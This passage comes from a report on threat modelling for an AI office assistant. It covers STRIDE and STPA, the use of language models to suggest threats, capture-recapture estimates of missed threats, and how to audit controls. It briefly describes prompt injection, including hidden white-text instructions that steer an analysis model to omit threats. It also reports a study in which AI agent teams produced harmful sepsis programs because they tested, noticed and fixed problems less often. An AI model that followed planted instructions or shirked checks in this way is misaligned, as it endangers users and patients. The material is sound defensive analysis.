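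The method also influenced what the students wrote. In the third year, they wrote access requirements before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, every team neglected how to confirm a user's identity. Afterwards, the teams covered this thoroughly, but they sometimes wrote about protecting data stores when they should have written about the information itself, probably because data-flow diagrams show data stores.

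Precision varies a lot too. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated a different STRIDE experiment with 45 students, who analysed a home monitoring system mostly in pairs. Average precision was 0.40 with one variant of the method and 0.43 with the other, compared with 0.62 and 0.58 in the original experiment. Strict marking explains part of the low result, since a threat without a written description or assumption counted as wrong. One team reported 63 wrong threats, but even without that team, its group averaged 6.5 wrong threats and 5.2 correct ones. Mbaka and Tuma didn't measure recall, so their study doesn't test the finding that teams overlook most threats. Its low precision does mean that a company shouldn't expect four out of five reported threats to be correct, as they were for Scandariato's students.

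Professionals also produce different threat lists from the same design. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, gave two teams of automotive experts the design of an app for updating vehicle software. A team of three used standard STRIDE and found 12 correct threats. A team of four used a variant that starts from the most important assets and found 13. Only six threats were on both lists, so each team found about two-thirds of the combined total of 19. The second team found all four of the first team's high-priority threats and four others that the first team missed. Where it missed one of these, the first team had written, for instance, "Repudiation is not a problem."

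Some of the differences were deliberate. Of the six threats that only the first team reported, the second team skipped three because its method involves ignoring less important parts, and considered the other three infeasible. Only one team used each method, so the study doesn't show how much of the difference came from the method and how much from the people. But whatever the reasons, a company that hires one team gets only that team's list.

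A health care study is a closer parallel to using STRIDE and STPA together. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts, Anderson and colleagues had two groups of five people examine the same London service, in which pharmacists manage patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. One group spent two hours using the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), a brainstorming method that uses prompts. The other spent six hours using Healthcare Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (HFMEA), which examines how each step of a process could fail.

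| | SWIFT | HFMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Risks found | 61 | 72 |
| Full match on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partial match | 11 | 14 |
| No match | 33 | 42 |

The numbers of matches differ because one risk on one list can match two on the other. If partial matches count as half, the HFMEA group found 37 per cent of the SWIFT group's risks, and the SWIFT group found 32 per cent of the HFMEA group's. The overlap was no better for the worst risks. Of the 12 the HFMEA group rated highest, none had a full match on the SWIFT list and seven had no match at all. Yet nine of the ten participants thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

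Potts and colleagues also compared both lists with risks already known from investigations of past incidents, staff interviews and meetings of the service's board. They describe the comparison without giving an overlap figure, but found that the lists matched these known risks even less than they matched each other. Earlier work had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a major problem, but both lists largely lacked it. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles. The HFMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it didn't fit the procedure.

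Both groups had worked from the same diagram, which covered only the steps under the service's own control. Two methods applied to one diagram can therefore both miss threats outside it. For the office assistant, different people should draw the STRIDE and STPA diagrams, and both diagrams should include the model's supplier and the customers who send documents. The team should also write down concerns that fit neither method, so nobody forgets them between meetings.

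### Failures that arise between agents

A team that works through a diagram one part at a time can miss a failure that no single part causes. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, measured such a failure in teams of AI agents. They asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where a missed case is fatal. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a project manager agent divided it among eight coder agents running on the same model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to 1,000 dollars per patient, but no program could do both, so the agents had to choose a balance.

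With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points below that of the single agent's programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. No attacker was involved, and all the agents had the same goals. But the Mythos Preview teams tested the complete program less often than the single agent did, noticed the harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they noticed. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility.

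Across the five models, the single agent's estimated advantage was 24 percentage points. It fell to 4 points once the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, so these three behaviours statistically account for 84 per cent of the gap. This is good evidence for one task. On a second task, building a news recommender, teams behaved similarly, but this consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The adjustment can't prove what caused the gap, and all the models came from Anthropic.

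A threat list organised by component would have entries for the manager and each coder, but every coder could complete its module as instructed and the program as a whole could still miss patients. An STPA analyst would look for the agent that can order a repair of the whole program, and for the feedback that would show that agent a repair is needed. In the basic set-up, the manager could read the files but not edit them, and the agents couldn't message one another once work had started. The most reliable remedy made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, let it change any file, and gave all the agents a written safety specification. Peer review and a group chat didn't reliably help.

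The office assistant currently uses one model. If the company later splits the work among an email agent, a document agent and a code agent, the email agent may use prices from the document agent without checking whose they are, as if the document agent had already checked. The team should repeat its analysis when the company makes that change, even if each new agent has passed its own tests.

### Language models as a source of candidate threats

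Deriving threats by hand is slow. The students in Scandariato's study needed an average of 33 minutes to identify each correct threat, not counting the time to document it. A language model can suggest hundreds of candidate threats much faster, and recent studies have begun to measure how good those candidates are.

Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, tested their own tool, which uses GPT-5, on two applications with deliberate flaws, so they could count how many of the flaws were covered by the threats it identified. In a banking application with 63 flaws, the tool covered 54 with one prompt, 52 with another, and 58 with the results combined. Microsoft's threat modelling tool, which draws on a fixed library of threats, covered 35 and missed all ten flaws in the bank's AI customer support.

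This measure favours long lists. Adamov and colleagues didn't count false positives, because a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching flaw. That is a fair point, but without that count a company can't tell how many suggestions its engineers would have to read to find the useful ones. Nguyen and colleagues drew their 193 threats from about 1,700 candidates. Assuming ten minutes each, checking every candidate would take over 280 hours.

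Using a model to help check threats can introduce new mistakes. In a pilot for Mbaka and Tuma (2024), *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation*, 41 students judged ten real threats and ten bogus ones. Students who could consult GPT-3.5 accepted more of the real threats, but also more of the bogus ones. Among students given a data-flow diagram, those with GPT-3.5 accepted an average of 8.1 real and 7.4 bogus threats, compared with 6.0 and 3.5 for those without it. Among students without a diagram, the averages were 9.4 and 4.7 with GPT-3.5, compared with 7.4 and 3.1 without it. GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, so these error rates are out of date. Students' readiness to trust the model may be a more lasting problem, since everyone with access to it took its first advice.

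Models can also misclassify threats. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, tested how well eight models in 52 configurations sorted threats to 5G networks into STRIDE's six types. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were inconsistent and too small for reliable threat modelling. The test included small models and models specialised for telecommunications or security, so the results may not apply to the strongest general models.

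For an evaluator, the more serious problem is that a model may repeat the frameworks in its training data. If the team asks for threats to an email assistant and the model rewords OWASP's list, OWASP will appear to cover close to 100 per cent of the threats, but only because its list is being compared with itself. The tool that Adamov and colleagues tested looks up STRIDE, OWASP's lists and ATLAS by design. This probably helps it find familiar flaws, but its output can't serve as an independent check on any of those frameworks. GPT-5 might also have seen the test applications during training, so the researchers renamed them to reduce the risk that it would recognise them.

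The team can test whether the model is reciting memorised threats by changing the description of the system. If the team deletes the notes and the model still lists false memories as a threat, its answers depend little on the design. The same is true if the team adds an imaginary printer for approved contracts and none of the threats mention it. Narrow questions also help, because "What could go wrong if this approval remained valid too long?" is harder to answer with a memorised list than "What are the threats to this assistant?" *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* reports that language models explored problems effectively when they followed the STPA checklist in this way. The team can then discard any candidate threat that doesn't name a part of the system and a sequence of events leading to harm.

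The model that helps with the analysis is also open to attack. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI-assisted safety tool and identifies as one hazard a tampered system description that steers the analysis. If the office assistant's team gives the model a customer's document as background, an attacker could use white text in that document to instruct the model to leave out a threat. The team should therefore finish its own list of threats before consulting a model, and record the model's suggestions separately, with the model version and prompt used.

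## Estimating how many threats remain unlisted

Once the office assistant's team has two threat lists that different people made separately, it can estimate how many threats are on neither. The more entries the lists share, the fewer threats probably remain unlisted. Ecologists use the same reasoning, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many animals they haven't seen.

No published study appears to have used capture-recapture, or the related methods below, to estimate how many threats a taxonomy of threats to AI systems leaves out. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), a survey of attacks on LLMs, counts 2,521 groups of attacks in the research literature and calls this a lower bound, but does not estimate how many more there are. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies one of the methods to machine learning, but uses it to estimate how often a deployed system meets conditions that its data barely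 cover, not how many threats are missing from a list. Most of the evidence on whether the methods work therefore comes from software testing.

### From a fish pond to two threat lists

Suppose a biologist catches 100 fish in a pond, marks them and puts them back. After the fish have mixed, she catches 80, and 20 of them, or a quarter, are marked. If this catch is typical, the 100 marked fish are about a quarter of all the fish in the pond, so the pond holds about 400.

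If n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches and m is the number of animals in both, the calculation is:

**Lincoln-Petersen estimate = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m**

This formula is biased for small samples and gives no answer if nothing overlaps. Chapman's version reduces the bias and always gives an answer:

**Chapman estimate = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1**

For threats, each list counts as one catch. Suppose one group uses STRIDE and lists 40 threats to the office assistant, another uses STPA and lists 30, and 20 threats are on both lists. Together, the groups have found 50 different threats. The STRIDE group found 20 of the STPA group's 30 threats, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all threats, there are 60 in total. Chapman's formula gives 41 × 31 ÷ 21 − 1, or about 59.5, which would leave about ten threats on neither list.

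The result depends heavily on the overlap. This table keeps the lists at 40 and 30 threats and changes only the number they share.

| Threats on both lists | Different threats found | Chapman estimate | Estimated number on neither list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 45 | 47.9 | 3 |
| 20 | 50 | 59.5 | 10 |
| 15 | 55 | 78.4 | 23 |
| 10 | 60 | 114.5 | 55 |
| 5 | 65 | 210.8 | 146 |

Halving the overlap from 20 to 10 makes the estimated number of missing threats almost six times as large. Chance adds further uncertainty, and the usual variance formula gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 50 to 70 threats in total for an overlap of 20, and 70 to 160 for an overlap of 10.

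### Classes with only one incident

Two other methods need only one collection of incidents, sorted into classes, and rely on the rarest classes. If many classes appear exactly once, there are probably others that the collection missed.

The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes, gives the chance that the next incident will belong to a class nobody has seen yet. Here f₁ is the number of classes with exactly one incident, and n is the number of incidents:

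**chance of a new class ≈ f₁ ÷ n**

Chao1, named after the statistician Anne Chao, estimates the total number of classes. S is the number of classes seen so far, and f₂ is the number with exactly two incidents:

**estimated total = S + [(n − 1) ÷ n] × f₁² ÷ 2f₂**

Suppose the team collects 40 incidents involving similar assistants and gives each one a class. The figures are illustrative.

| Class | Incidents |
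|---|---|
| Hostile instruction in an email | 13 |
| Hostile instruction in a document | 9 |
| Email with the wrong customer's data | 6 |
| Employee reaches files closed to her | 4 |
| Malicious package in proposed code | 2 |
| Confidential data copied into readable notes | 2 |
| False entry in the notes | 1 |
| Old approval applied to a changed draft | 1 |
| Budget used up by long emails | 1 |
| Hidden flaw in the supplied model | 1 |

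Four classes have one incident and two classes have two. The chance that the next incident belongs to a new class is therefore about 4/40, or 10 per cent. Chao1 gives 10 + (39/40) × 16/4, or about 13.9 classes, so about four are still unseen. Böhme (2018) explains in *STADS* that Chao1 is better read as a lower bound, because the sample may contain very little information about the rarest classes.

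Both figures are uncertain with so few incidents. If a coder reclassifies one of the two package incidents as a hostile email, f₁ becomes 5, f₂ becomes 1, and the Chao1 estimate rises from 14 to 22. Good-Turing is steadier, but Böhme cites a result that guarantees only that its mean squared error is at most 1/n, which for 40 incidents allows a typical error of up to 16 percentage points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses the estimate for a different purpose, quotes a stricter guarantee that holds whatever the true frequencies are. Under that guarantee, the team would need about 2,600 incidents to be 95 per cent sure of an error below 10 points.

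The estimates also concern classes missing from the incidents, but a published framework may already list some of the four unseen classes because its makers thought of them before anyone suffered such an attack.

When coders can assign several classes to one incident, a single incident may be the only example of three classes. Dividing f₁ by n then overstates the chance that the next incident will include a new class. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, instead count the incidents that contain at least one class seen only once. If one incident accounted for three of the four rare classes above, their method would give 2/40, or 5 per cent, instead of 10 per cent. On eight real programs, the method's median error was a fifth of Good-Turing's.

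### How the estimates performed on software

Software engineers have tried capture-recapture since the 1970s, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001). In 1972 Mills proposed planting artificial defects in a program and seeing what share of them the testers found. But planted defects tend to be easier to find than real ones. A year later Basin used two testers and treated the defects one of them found as the marked set, in place of planted ones. In 1992 Eick and colleagues applied the method to software inspections, in which several people read the same document. Nobody knew how many defects the documents in their 13 review sessions contained, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors thought so, but this is weak support because people who have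 all missed a defect will also think that few remain.

Briand and colleagues ran a better test because they knew how many defects there were to find. NASA professionals had inspected eight requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects each, and the researchers calculated what every possible team of two to six inspectors would have estimated. The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no formula was accurate enough to be useful, and the best one for three inspectors typically fell 27 per cent short. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, likewise found that the method underestimates the remaining faults because software inspections don't fully meet its assumptions.

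A company with two threat lists therefore has fewer than the method needed to be usable for software documents. If it can get four or more lists, Briand and colleagues recommend a jackknife estimate, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others. Its simplest form multiplies the number of threats that appear on only one of k lists by (k − 1)/k, then adds the result to the total number found. For the lists of 40 and 30 threats above, it gives 50 + 30/2 = 65, so changing the formula alone raises the estimated number of missing threats from about 10 to 15.

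Böhme applied Good-Turing and Chao1 to fuzzing, in which a tool tests a program by feeding it many varied inputs. He treats each route through the program's code as a species. In one example, the tool had found 4,944 routes through an image-processing program after 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs. Of these, 447 had turned up once and 70 twice, so Chao1 gives a total of about 6,370. By 24 hours the estimate had fallen to about 5,200. After a week the tool had found 5,392 routes, and the estimate had settled at 5,408. So the 12-hour estimate was probably almost 1,000 too high, and the 24-hour estimate was certainly too low. In tests on six programs, Böhme found that the errors shrank as the tool ran for longer. But a threat analyst has only dozens or perhaps thousands of incidents to work from.

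Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas applied the same idea to people instead of machines in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (July 2026). They treat each report from a test user as a draw from the population of users. The number of defects reported exactly once, divided by the number of reports, is then an upper bound on the chance that a user will meet a defect nobody has reported. This bound is more useful to a company than a count of defects, because ten defects in an obscure menu may affect fewer people than one on the sign-in screen.

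However, the bound holds only on average, so a company can't safely treat its own estimate as a ceiling. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3 per cent and the true risk 27.7 per cent, but the estimate was below the true risk in 47 per cent of samples. With 100 reports, that fell to 11 per cent.

The method also requires data on how often people met each defect. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn against using a curated list with a single entry per defect. A public register of vulnerabilities is such a list. If every entry were its own class, each class would appear once, and Good-Turing would give a 100 per cent chance that the next entry is new. This is correct for the register but doesn't measure how likely the next attack is to be new.

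### Why threats break the assumptions

Defects in a finished document are fairly similar to fish in a pond, since their number is fixed and two inspectors can confirm they found the same defect by pointing to the same sentence. Threats are less similar, and some of the differences push the estimate too high while others push it too low.

| Problem | What it does to the data | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
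| The lists share sources | Adds overlap | Too low |
| Some threats are hard for everybody to find | Concentrates the overlap on easy threats | Too low |
| The same threat has different names | Hides overlap | Too high |
| A list includes threats that aren't real | Adds entries that nobody else has | Too high |
| The groups look for different things | Reduces overlap | Too high |
| Attackers and systems change | Adds threats after the lists are finished | Too low for the future |

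**Shared sources** can make two lists look much more complete than they are. Suppose the office assistant faces 100 threats. Two independent groups that list 40 and 30 of them would share about 12, and Chapman's formula would give an estimate of about 97. If both groups also draw on the same OWASP list and the overlap rises to 20, the estimate falls to 59.5. An evaluator who has traced the shared source can remove all its threats from both lists and estimate only the number of threats outside that source.

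**Uneven difficulty** causes a similar error even if the groups have never met. Suppose half of 100 threats are obvious, and each group has an 80 per cent chance of finding any one of them. The other half are obscure, with a 10 per cent chance. Each group will list about 45 threats, and the lists will share 32 or 33, almost all of them obvious. The estimate is then about 62 rather than 100. Threats that neither group could have found, such as those outside a diagram that both groups used, don't affect the estimate.

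**Different names** for the same threat can distort the estimate, because the formulas use the number of threats on both lists. The attack literature has far more names than attacks. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* sorts its 2,521 groups into a taxonomy with only 507 entries at the lowest level, and describes 507 as closer to the real number of attacks. If the office assistant's team failed to recognise five of its 20 shared threats because their names differed, the estimate would rise from 59.5 to 78.4.

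The matching rule greatly affects the estimate for real lists, such as the 61 and 72 risks in the health care study by Potts and colleagues. Chapman's formula gives a total of about 250 risks if only the 17 full matches on the shorter list count as overlap, and about 155 if partial matches count too.

In *Inferring the size of the causal universe*, Berenberg and Bagrow (2018) faced this problem with three collections of cause-and-effect statements, where different phrases can describe the same thing. They used software to merge phrases with very similar meanings, then used the overlap between collections to estimate that people recognise about 293,000 causes and effects, about 6 per cent of which were in the collections. This is probably the closest precedent for threat lists. The results also show how weak an estimate becomes when the collections overlap little. The collections contained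 an estimated 0.198 per cent of all links between causes and effects, plus or minus 0.174 percentage points.

Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, avoid matching altogether. They use only the number of defects that each of two inspectors finds in each item, and estimate the total from how closely the two counts rise and fall together. But in their simulation with 100 items and an average of ten defects per item, the estimate still had a standard deviation of about 2.5, and few companies have 100 comparable assistants for two groups to review.

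**Invalid threats** inflate the estimated total because another group is unlikely to invent the same ones. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) measured a version of this error in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis*. They used text searches to find where parts of a computer-checked proof rely on one another, and compared the results with a complete index. When 81.8 per cent of a search's results were correct, the capture-recapture estimate was 1.22 times the true number (1 divided by 0.818). They point out that this follows from the algebra when the other list is perfect. If both lists contain errors and none of the errors coincide, the effects multiply. Two threat lists with the 81 per cent precision of Scandariato's students would then give an estimate about 1.5 times the true number, so the team should remove invalid threats before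 counting.

**Groups that look for different things** also find fewer threats in common, which makes the formula's estimate too high. Tuma and colleagues studied two automotive teams that listed 12 and 13 threats, with six in common. Chapman's formula gives a total of 25, six more than the 19 the teams found. If the team with 13 had also listed the three threats that its method led it to skip, the estimate would have been about 21, leaving two threats unfound instead of six. The office assistant's team faces the same problem, because it chose STRIDE and STPA partly for their differences.

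Change over time is the hardest problem to correct. *Capture Recapture* (Fewster, 2015) describes ecologists' methods for populations with births, deaths and migration, but these need samples from several dates. Good-Turing assumes that the next incident will arise in the same way as earlier ones. Because attackers adapt to defences, the real chance that the next incident belongs to a new class is probably higher than the Good-Turing estimate, f₁/n.

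Fuzzing has a milder version of this problem, because many tools use earlier results to choose their next inputs. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* that earlier evaluations found species estimates to be systematically too low for such tools. They suspect that this feedback is a cause and plan to test this by comparing tools with and without it.

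There may be no fixed total to estimate. In *The Architecture of Errors*, a paper on ordinary mistakes by language models, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) argue that no finite catalogue can cover every failure across an unlimited range of tasks. They assume, without proving it, that the number of recurring failures can level off within one deployment with fixed tasks, tools, users and documents. An estimate of unlisted threats makes sense only for one version of the system, one date and one level of detail.

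### Using the estimate

These errors don't reliably cancel out, but evaluators can choose whether to err high or low. To test whether the lists are far from complete, they should make the estimate as low as the evidence allows by counting doubtful pairs as matches and removing doubtful threats. If the estimate is still well above the number of threats found, the lists almost certainly have large gaps, unless the groups were looking for different things.

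The health care lists pass this test. Even if every partial match counts as a match, the estimate is 155 risks, with a 95 per cent range of about 123 to 187, and the two groups had found only about 105. The groups used different methods, which may explain some of the difference. But both lists also lacked some known risks, so they had gaps even if the estimate is wrong.

A low estimate of unlisted threats doesn't prove that a list is complete. If two groups copy the same ten threats from a website, n₁, n₂ and m are all 10, and Chapman's formula estimates a total of ten, with none missing. Two careful groups that had each found every threat would produce the same numbers if there were only ten. An evaluator can tell these cases apart only by examining how the groups made their lists.

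For the office assistant, the estimate of 59.5 threats is weak evidence, because its range of 50 to 70 allows for anything from no unlisted threats to 20. The team can test the estimate by asking a third group to make a list. If 9.5 of 59.5 threats are still unlisted, about 16 per cent of the third group's threats should be new, or about five in a list of 30. If 12 are new, the estimate was probably too low, and the company has good reason to pay for a fourth list. If none are new, the team should check whether the third group knew the earlier lists before treating the result as reassuring.

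Even a good estimate of how many threats are missing doesn't measure how serious they are. Ten missing threats could all be trivial, or one of them could let an outsider read every contract, so the team shouldn't use a low estimate to justify giving the assistant wider permissions.

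## Checking that the controls can be carried out and answer the threats

A framework with a class for every threat can still leave a company undefended if its controls are too vague to carry out or wouldn't stop the attack. The last acceptance statement for the office assistant covers part of this problem by requiring every class of serious threat to lead to at least one control that the company can carry out without the model supplier's help.

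### A test for a single control

A control is specific enough if its text and accompanying guidance answer five questions:

1. Who acts?
2. What do they act on?
3. When do they act, or after what event?
4. What evidence shows that they acted?
5. What result would count as failure?

The last question is easy to neglect. The control "Review the assistant's permissions every quarter" sets a schedule, and meeting minutes could serve as evidence that the review took place. But a team could find excessive permissions, leave them in place, and still have carried out the control.

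Even a requirement that looks testable can be inadequate. OWASP publishes the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), a catalogue of requirements that are all supposed to be verifiable. In version 1.0, requirement C9.4.3 is "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." The credentials are the passwords or keys an agent uses to prove its identity to other systems, and rotating them means replacing them. The requirement doesn't limit the time between replacements, so a company that scheduled them every ten years would comply. The right-hand column of this table shows the control rewritten for the office assistant, with illustrative numbers.

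| Question | C9.4.3 | Rewritten control |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Not stated | The platform engineer on duty |
| On what? | Agent identity credentials | The assistant's credentials for the mailbox, document store, code repository and notes |
| When? | On a schedule that the company defines | At least every 30 days, and within an hour of a suspected theft |
| What evidence? | Not stated | A dated log entry for each replacement, and a quarterly test in which an auditor tries the old credentials |
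| What is failure? | No schedule, or a missed date | A credential more than 30 days old, a replacement without a log entry, or an old credential that still works |

Adding "every 30 days" would not have been enough, because an engineer could issue new credentials on time but forget to cancel the old ones, and a thief could keep using them. The auditor's test catches this mistake, but a log of replacements would miss it.

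One control can also have several parts that each need their own evidence. *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, an April 2026 draft of the AISVS chapter on agents, separates human approval into the policy that sets which actions need it, the mechanism that blocks an action until it is approved, and the log of approvals. A company with a good policy and a complete log may still have an assistant that can send email without waiting for approval.

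Publishers have good reason to leave some answers open, because a schedule that suits a small office may be too slow for a bank. So an evaluator should distinguish a blank that the company must fill in from a vague word that it can ignore. C9.4.3 at least requires the company to define a schedule. OWASP also has a research wiki with audit steps and evidence to collect for each of the 191 requirements, so an evaluator should read the wiki page before failing a requirement for lack of evidence.

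### Governance guidance and testable requirements

Governance guidance sets out what an organisation should decide and who should be responsible. A testable requirement is a condition that an assessor can find to be true or false. An organisation needs both: "Decide how much risk from hostile email you will accept" can't be a pass-or-fail test of software, but without that decision nobody knows how strict the tests should be. Three current projects aim to give organisations more specific controls than governance guidance does.

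| Project | Edition and size | What an entry provides | What the company must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's AISVS | 1.0, with 191 requirements | A condition to verify, at one of three levels of assurance | Names, dates and limits |
| Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix | 1.1 (July 2026), with 247 control objectives | An objective, the kind of organisation responsible for it, and audit guidelines | Tests for its own system |
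| NIST's control overlays for AI | Outline of January 2026, with 11 sample controls | A general security control, with advice on applying it to predictive AI | Most schedules and limits, and anything specific to agents |

OWASP says AISVS is not a governance framework and leaves governance to documents such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. It recommends at least AISVS's middle assurance level for most production systems.

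The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives the most help in working out who should carry out each control. It divides its guidelines by role, with separate advice for the model provider, the application provider and the customer, among others (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). This helps the office assistant's team because a control that only the model's supplier can carry out doesn't satisfy the acceptance statement.

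Bregkou also compares the matrix with five other documents. NIST's framework and its companion on generative AI fully match 18 of the 247 controls, partly match 119 and have no counterpart for 110. She explains that gaps are expected because the NIST documents are risk frameworks rather than control catalogues. Many of the unmatched controls concern topics such as data centres and encryption keys, which NIST covers elsewhere.

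The type of gap matters more than the number of gaps. AIUC-1, another of the five documents, is a certification standard for AI agents and has no counterpart for 104 of the controls. Of these, 97 are ordinary company controls, such as physical security and staff vetting, which AIUC-1 leaves to other standards by design. The other seven are specific to AI, and they include a control against prompt injection, whose absence matters more for the office assistant than the absence of the 97 company controls.

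NIST's overlays are the least finished of the three projects. An overlay adapts controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general security catalogue, to a particular kind of system. NIST's outline (2026) covers predictive AI, such as software that forecasts machine failures or screens job applicants. It links each of its eleven sample controls to attacks in NIST's 2025 taxonomy, which is useful for checking coverage. None is linked to indirect prompt injection, which is reasonable for predictive AI but makes the outline a poor guide for an email assistant.

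Ten of the eleven samples add only explanatory discussion to the existing control. In the discussion of access rights, for instance, "organizations consider assigning unique, non-shared identities" to the services that run a model. A company could consider this, decide against it, and still have followed the text. The exception is vulnerability scanning, which the outline proposes doing at deployment, after significant changes to the model, and at intervals the organisation chooses. This is better, but a company still has to decide which changes are significant.

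The samples were only meant to show reviewers the proposed level of detail, and NIST listed dozens of other controls for possible inclusion. But users have little more to work with yet. In October 2026, NIST's page for the renamed project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed overlays for language model assistants and agents as proposals. The overlays are also voluntary, and NIST invites organisations to use as many or as few of the suggestions as they find relevant.

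### A line-by-line audit of three governance documents

In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when organisations use three governance documents as security guides: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, the European Union's assessment list for trustworthy AI.

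Five auditors read the documents separately, line by line. They recorded a "security concern" wherever a recommendation could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written. They agreed closely on whether a passage raised a concern (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.84 and 0.90). They then gave each concern a root cause, a probability and a severity. Four experts from outside the audit team reviewed some of the concerns, mainly the most serious, and rejected any that fewer than three of them supported.

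The audit produced 136 concerns with four root causes.

| Root cause | ICO toolkit | ALTAI | NIST | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-defined process: instructions for doing it securely are missing | 9 | 19 | 32 | 60 |
| Ambiguous specification: readers could interpret the text differently | 8 | 5 | 20 | 33 |
| Data vulnerability: sensitive data could leak | 11 | 4 | 16 | 31 |
| Unenforceable control: nobody could enforce it as written | 2 | 0 | 10 | 12 |
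| Total | 30 | 28 | 78 | 136 |

Under-defined processes account for 44 per cent of the concerns, and many of these processes leave at least one question in the five-question test unanswered. For example, the auditors objected that NIST's document doesn't explain when a system "exceeds risk tolerances", so two companies could make opposite decisions about switching off the same system.

A small addition can make a control enforceable. The auditors had judged that the ICO's advice to consult a data protection officer could not be enforced. In their review, the experts pointed out that a company could document the consultation, which would give an auditor something to check.

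Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that the ICO toolkit and ALTAI exist to protect people's rights or promote trustworthy AI, not to impose strict security controls. They object that organisations rely on the three documents for security anyway, and don't claim that any of them fails at its original purpose. The warning is fair, but it means the number of concerns is a poor measure of the documents' quality.

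The audit also treats each document as an organisation's only guidance, although a company that uses NIST's framework probably has other security rules. It doesn't estimate how many problems the auditors missed. It illustrates its concerns with real incidents, but these aren't evidence that the documents cause harm. One incident used for NIST's framework, the theft of data from the health insurer Anthem in 2015, happened eight years before the framework appeared.

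### The claim that NIST leaves 69.23 per cent of risks unaddressed

The audit's most quoted result is that NIST's framework "leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed". This sounds as if somebody listed the risks to AI systems and found that NIST covered fewer than a third of them. But the formula measures something else:

**compliance-security gap = concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ all concerns**

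Both numbers count concerns that the auditors raised about the text. They include a concern in the numerator based on its probability and severity, without checking whether the framework addresses it. The gap is therefore the share of their concerns that they considered serious. If they had found another 78 trivial problems in NIST's document, the gap would have halved, even though the document would have looked worse. A document with one serious flaw and no others would have a gap of 100 per cent.

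The published percentages also don't match the published counts.

| Document | Concerns | High or extremely high | Share from the counts | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63.3% | 80.00% |
| NIST | 78 | 49 | 62.8% | 69.23% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 60.7% | 75.00% |

The three documents are almost equal when compared by the counts, and the wide gap between the ICO toolkit and NIST's framework disappears. The published NIST figure would be correct only if there were 54 serious concerns instead of 49. The paper's discussion section gives another value for the same measure, 56.41 per cent, which would require 44. One of the paper's tables also swaps the rows for NIST and ALTAI, so a reader who relied on it would assign 78 concerns to the wrong document.

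Two different rating rules may explain part of the discrepancy. The risk matrix in the paper's appendix rates a likely but only moderately severe concern as medium, while the rule accompanying the formula rates it as high. Five such concerns in NIST's document would turn 49 into 54. The paper doesn't give enough detail to confirm this.

The audit's other scores need similar care. For example, the average "root cause vulnerability score" is 0.33 for ALTAI and 0.25 for the other two documents, which Madhavan and colleagues interpret as a sign that ALTAI's weaknesses are more concentrated. But each root cause's score is its share of the total risk, so a document's scores always add up to 1. Their average is therefore 1 divided by the number of root causes, which is three for ALTAI and four for each of the others.

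The "attack vector potential index" mostly reflects how far a framework's concerns cluster under one root cause, although its name suggests a measure of exposure to attackers. The index multiplies each root cause's share of the concerns by its share of the risk, then adds the results. Squaring the shares of the concerns and adding them gives 0.51 for ALTAI, 0.30 for the ICO toolkit and 0.29 for NIST, which are exactly the published values. ALTAI has the highest value because 19 of its 28 concerns are under-defined processes.

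The written objections are more useful than any of these scores. A company that relies on NIST's framework can use the objections to find and write the instructions its own procedures lack.

### A matrix of threats and controls

Once each control is specific enough, the evaluator checks whether the controls answer the threats. Suppose the framework under review leads the office assistant's team to seven controls that the company can carry out itself:

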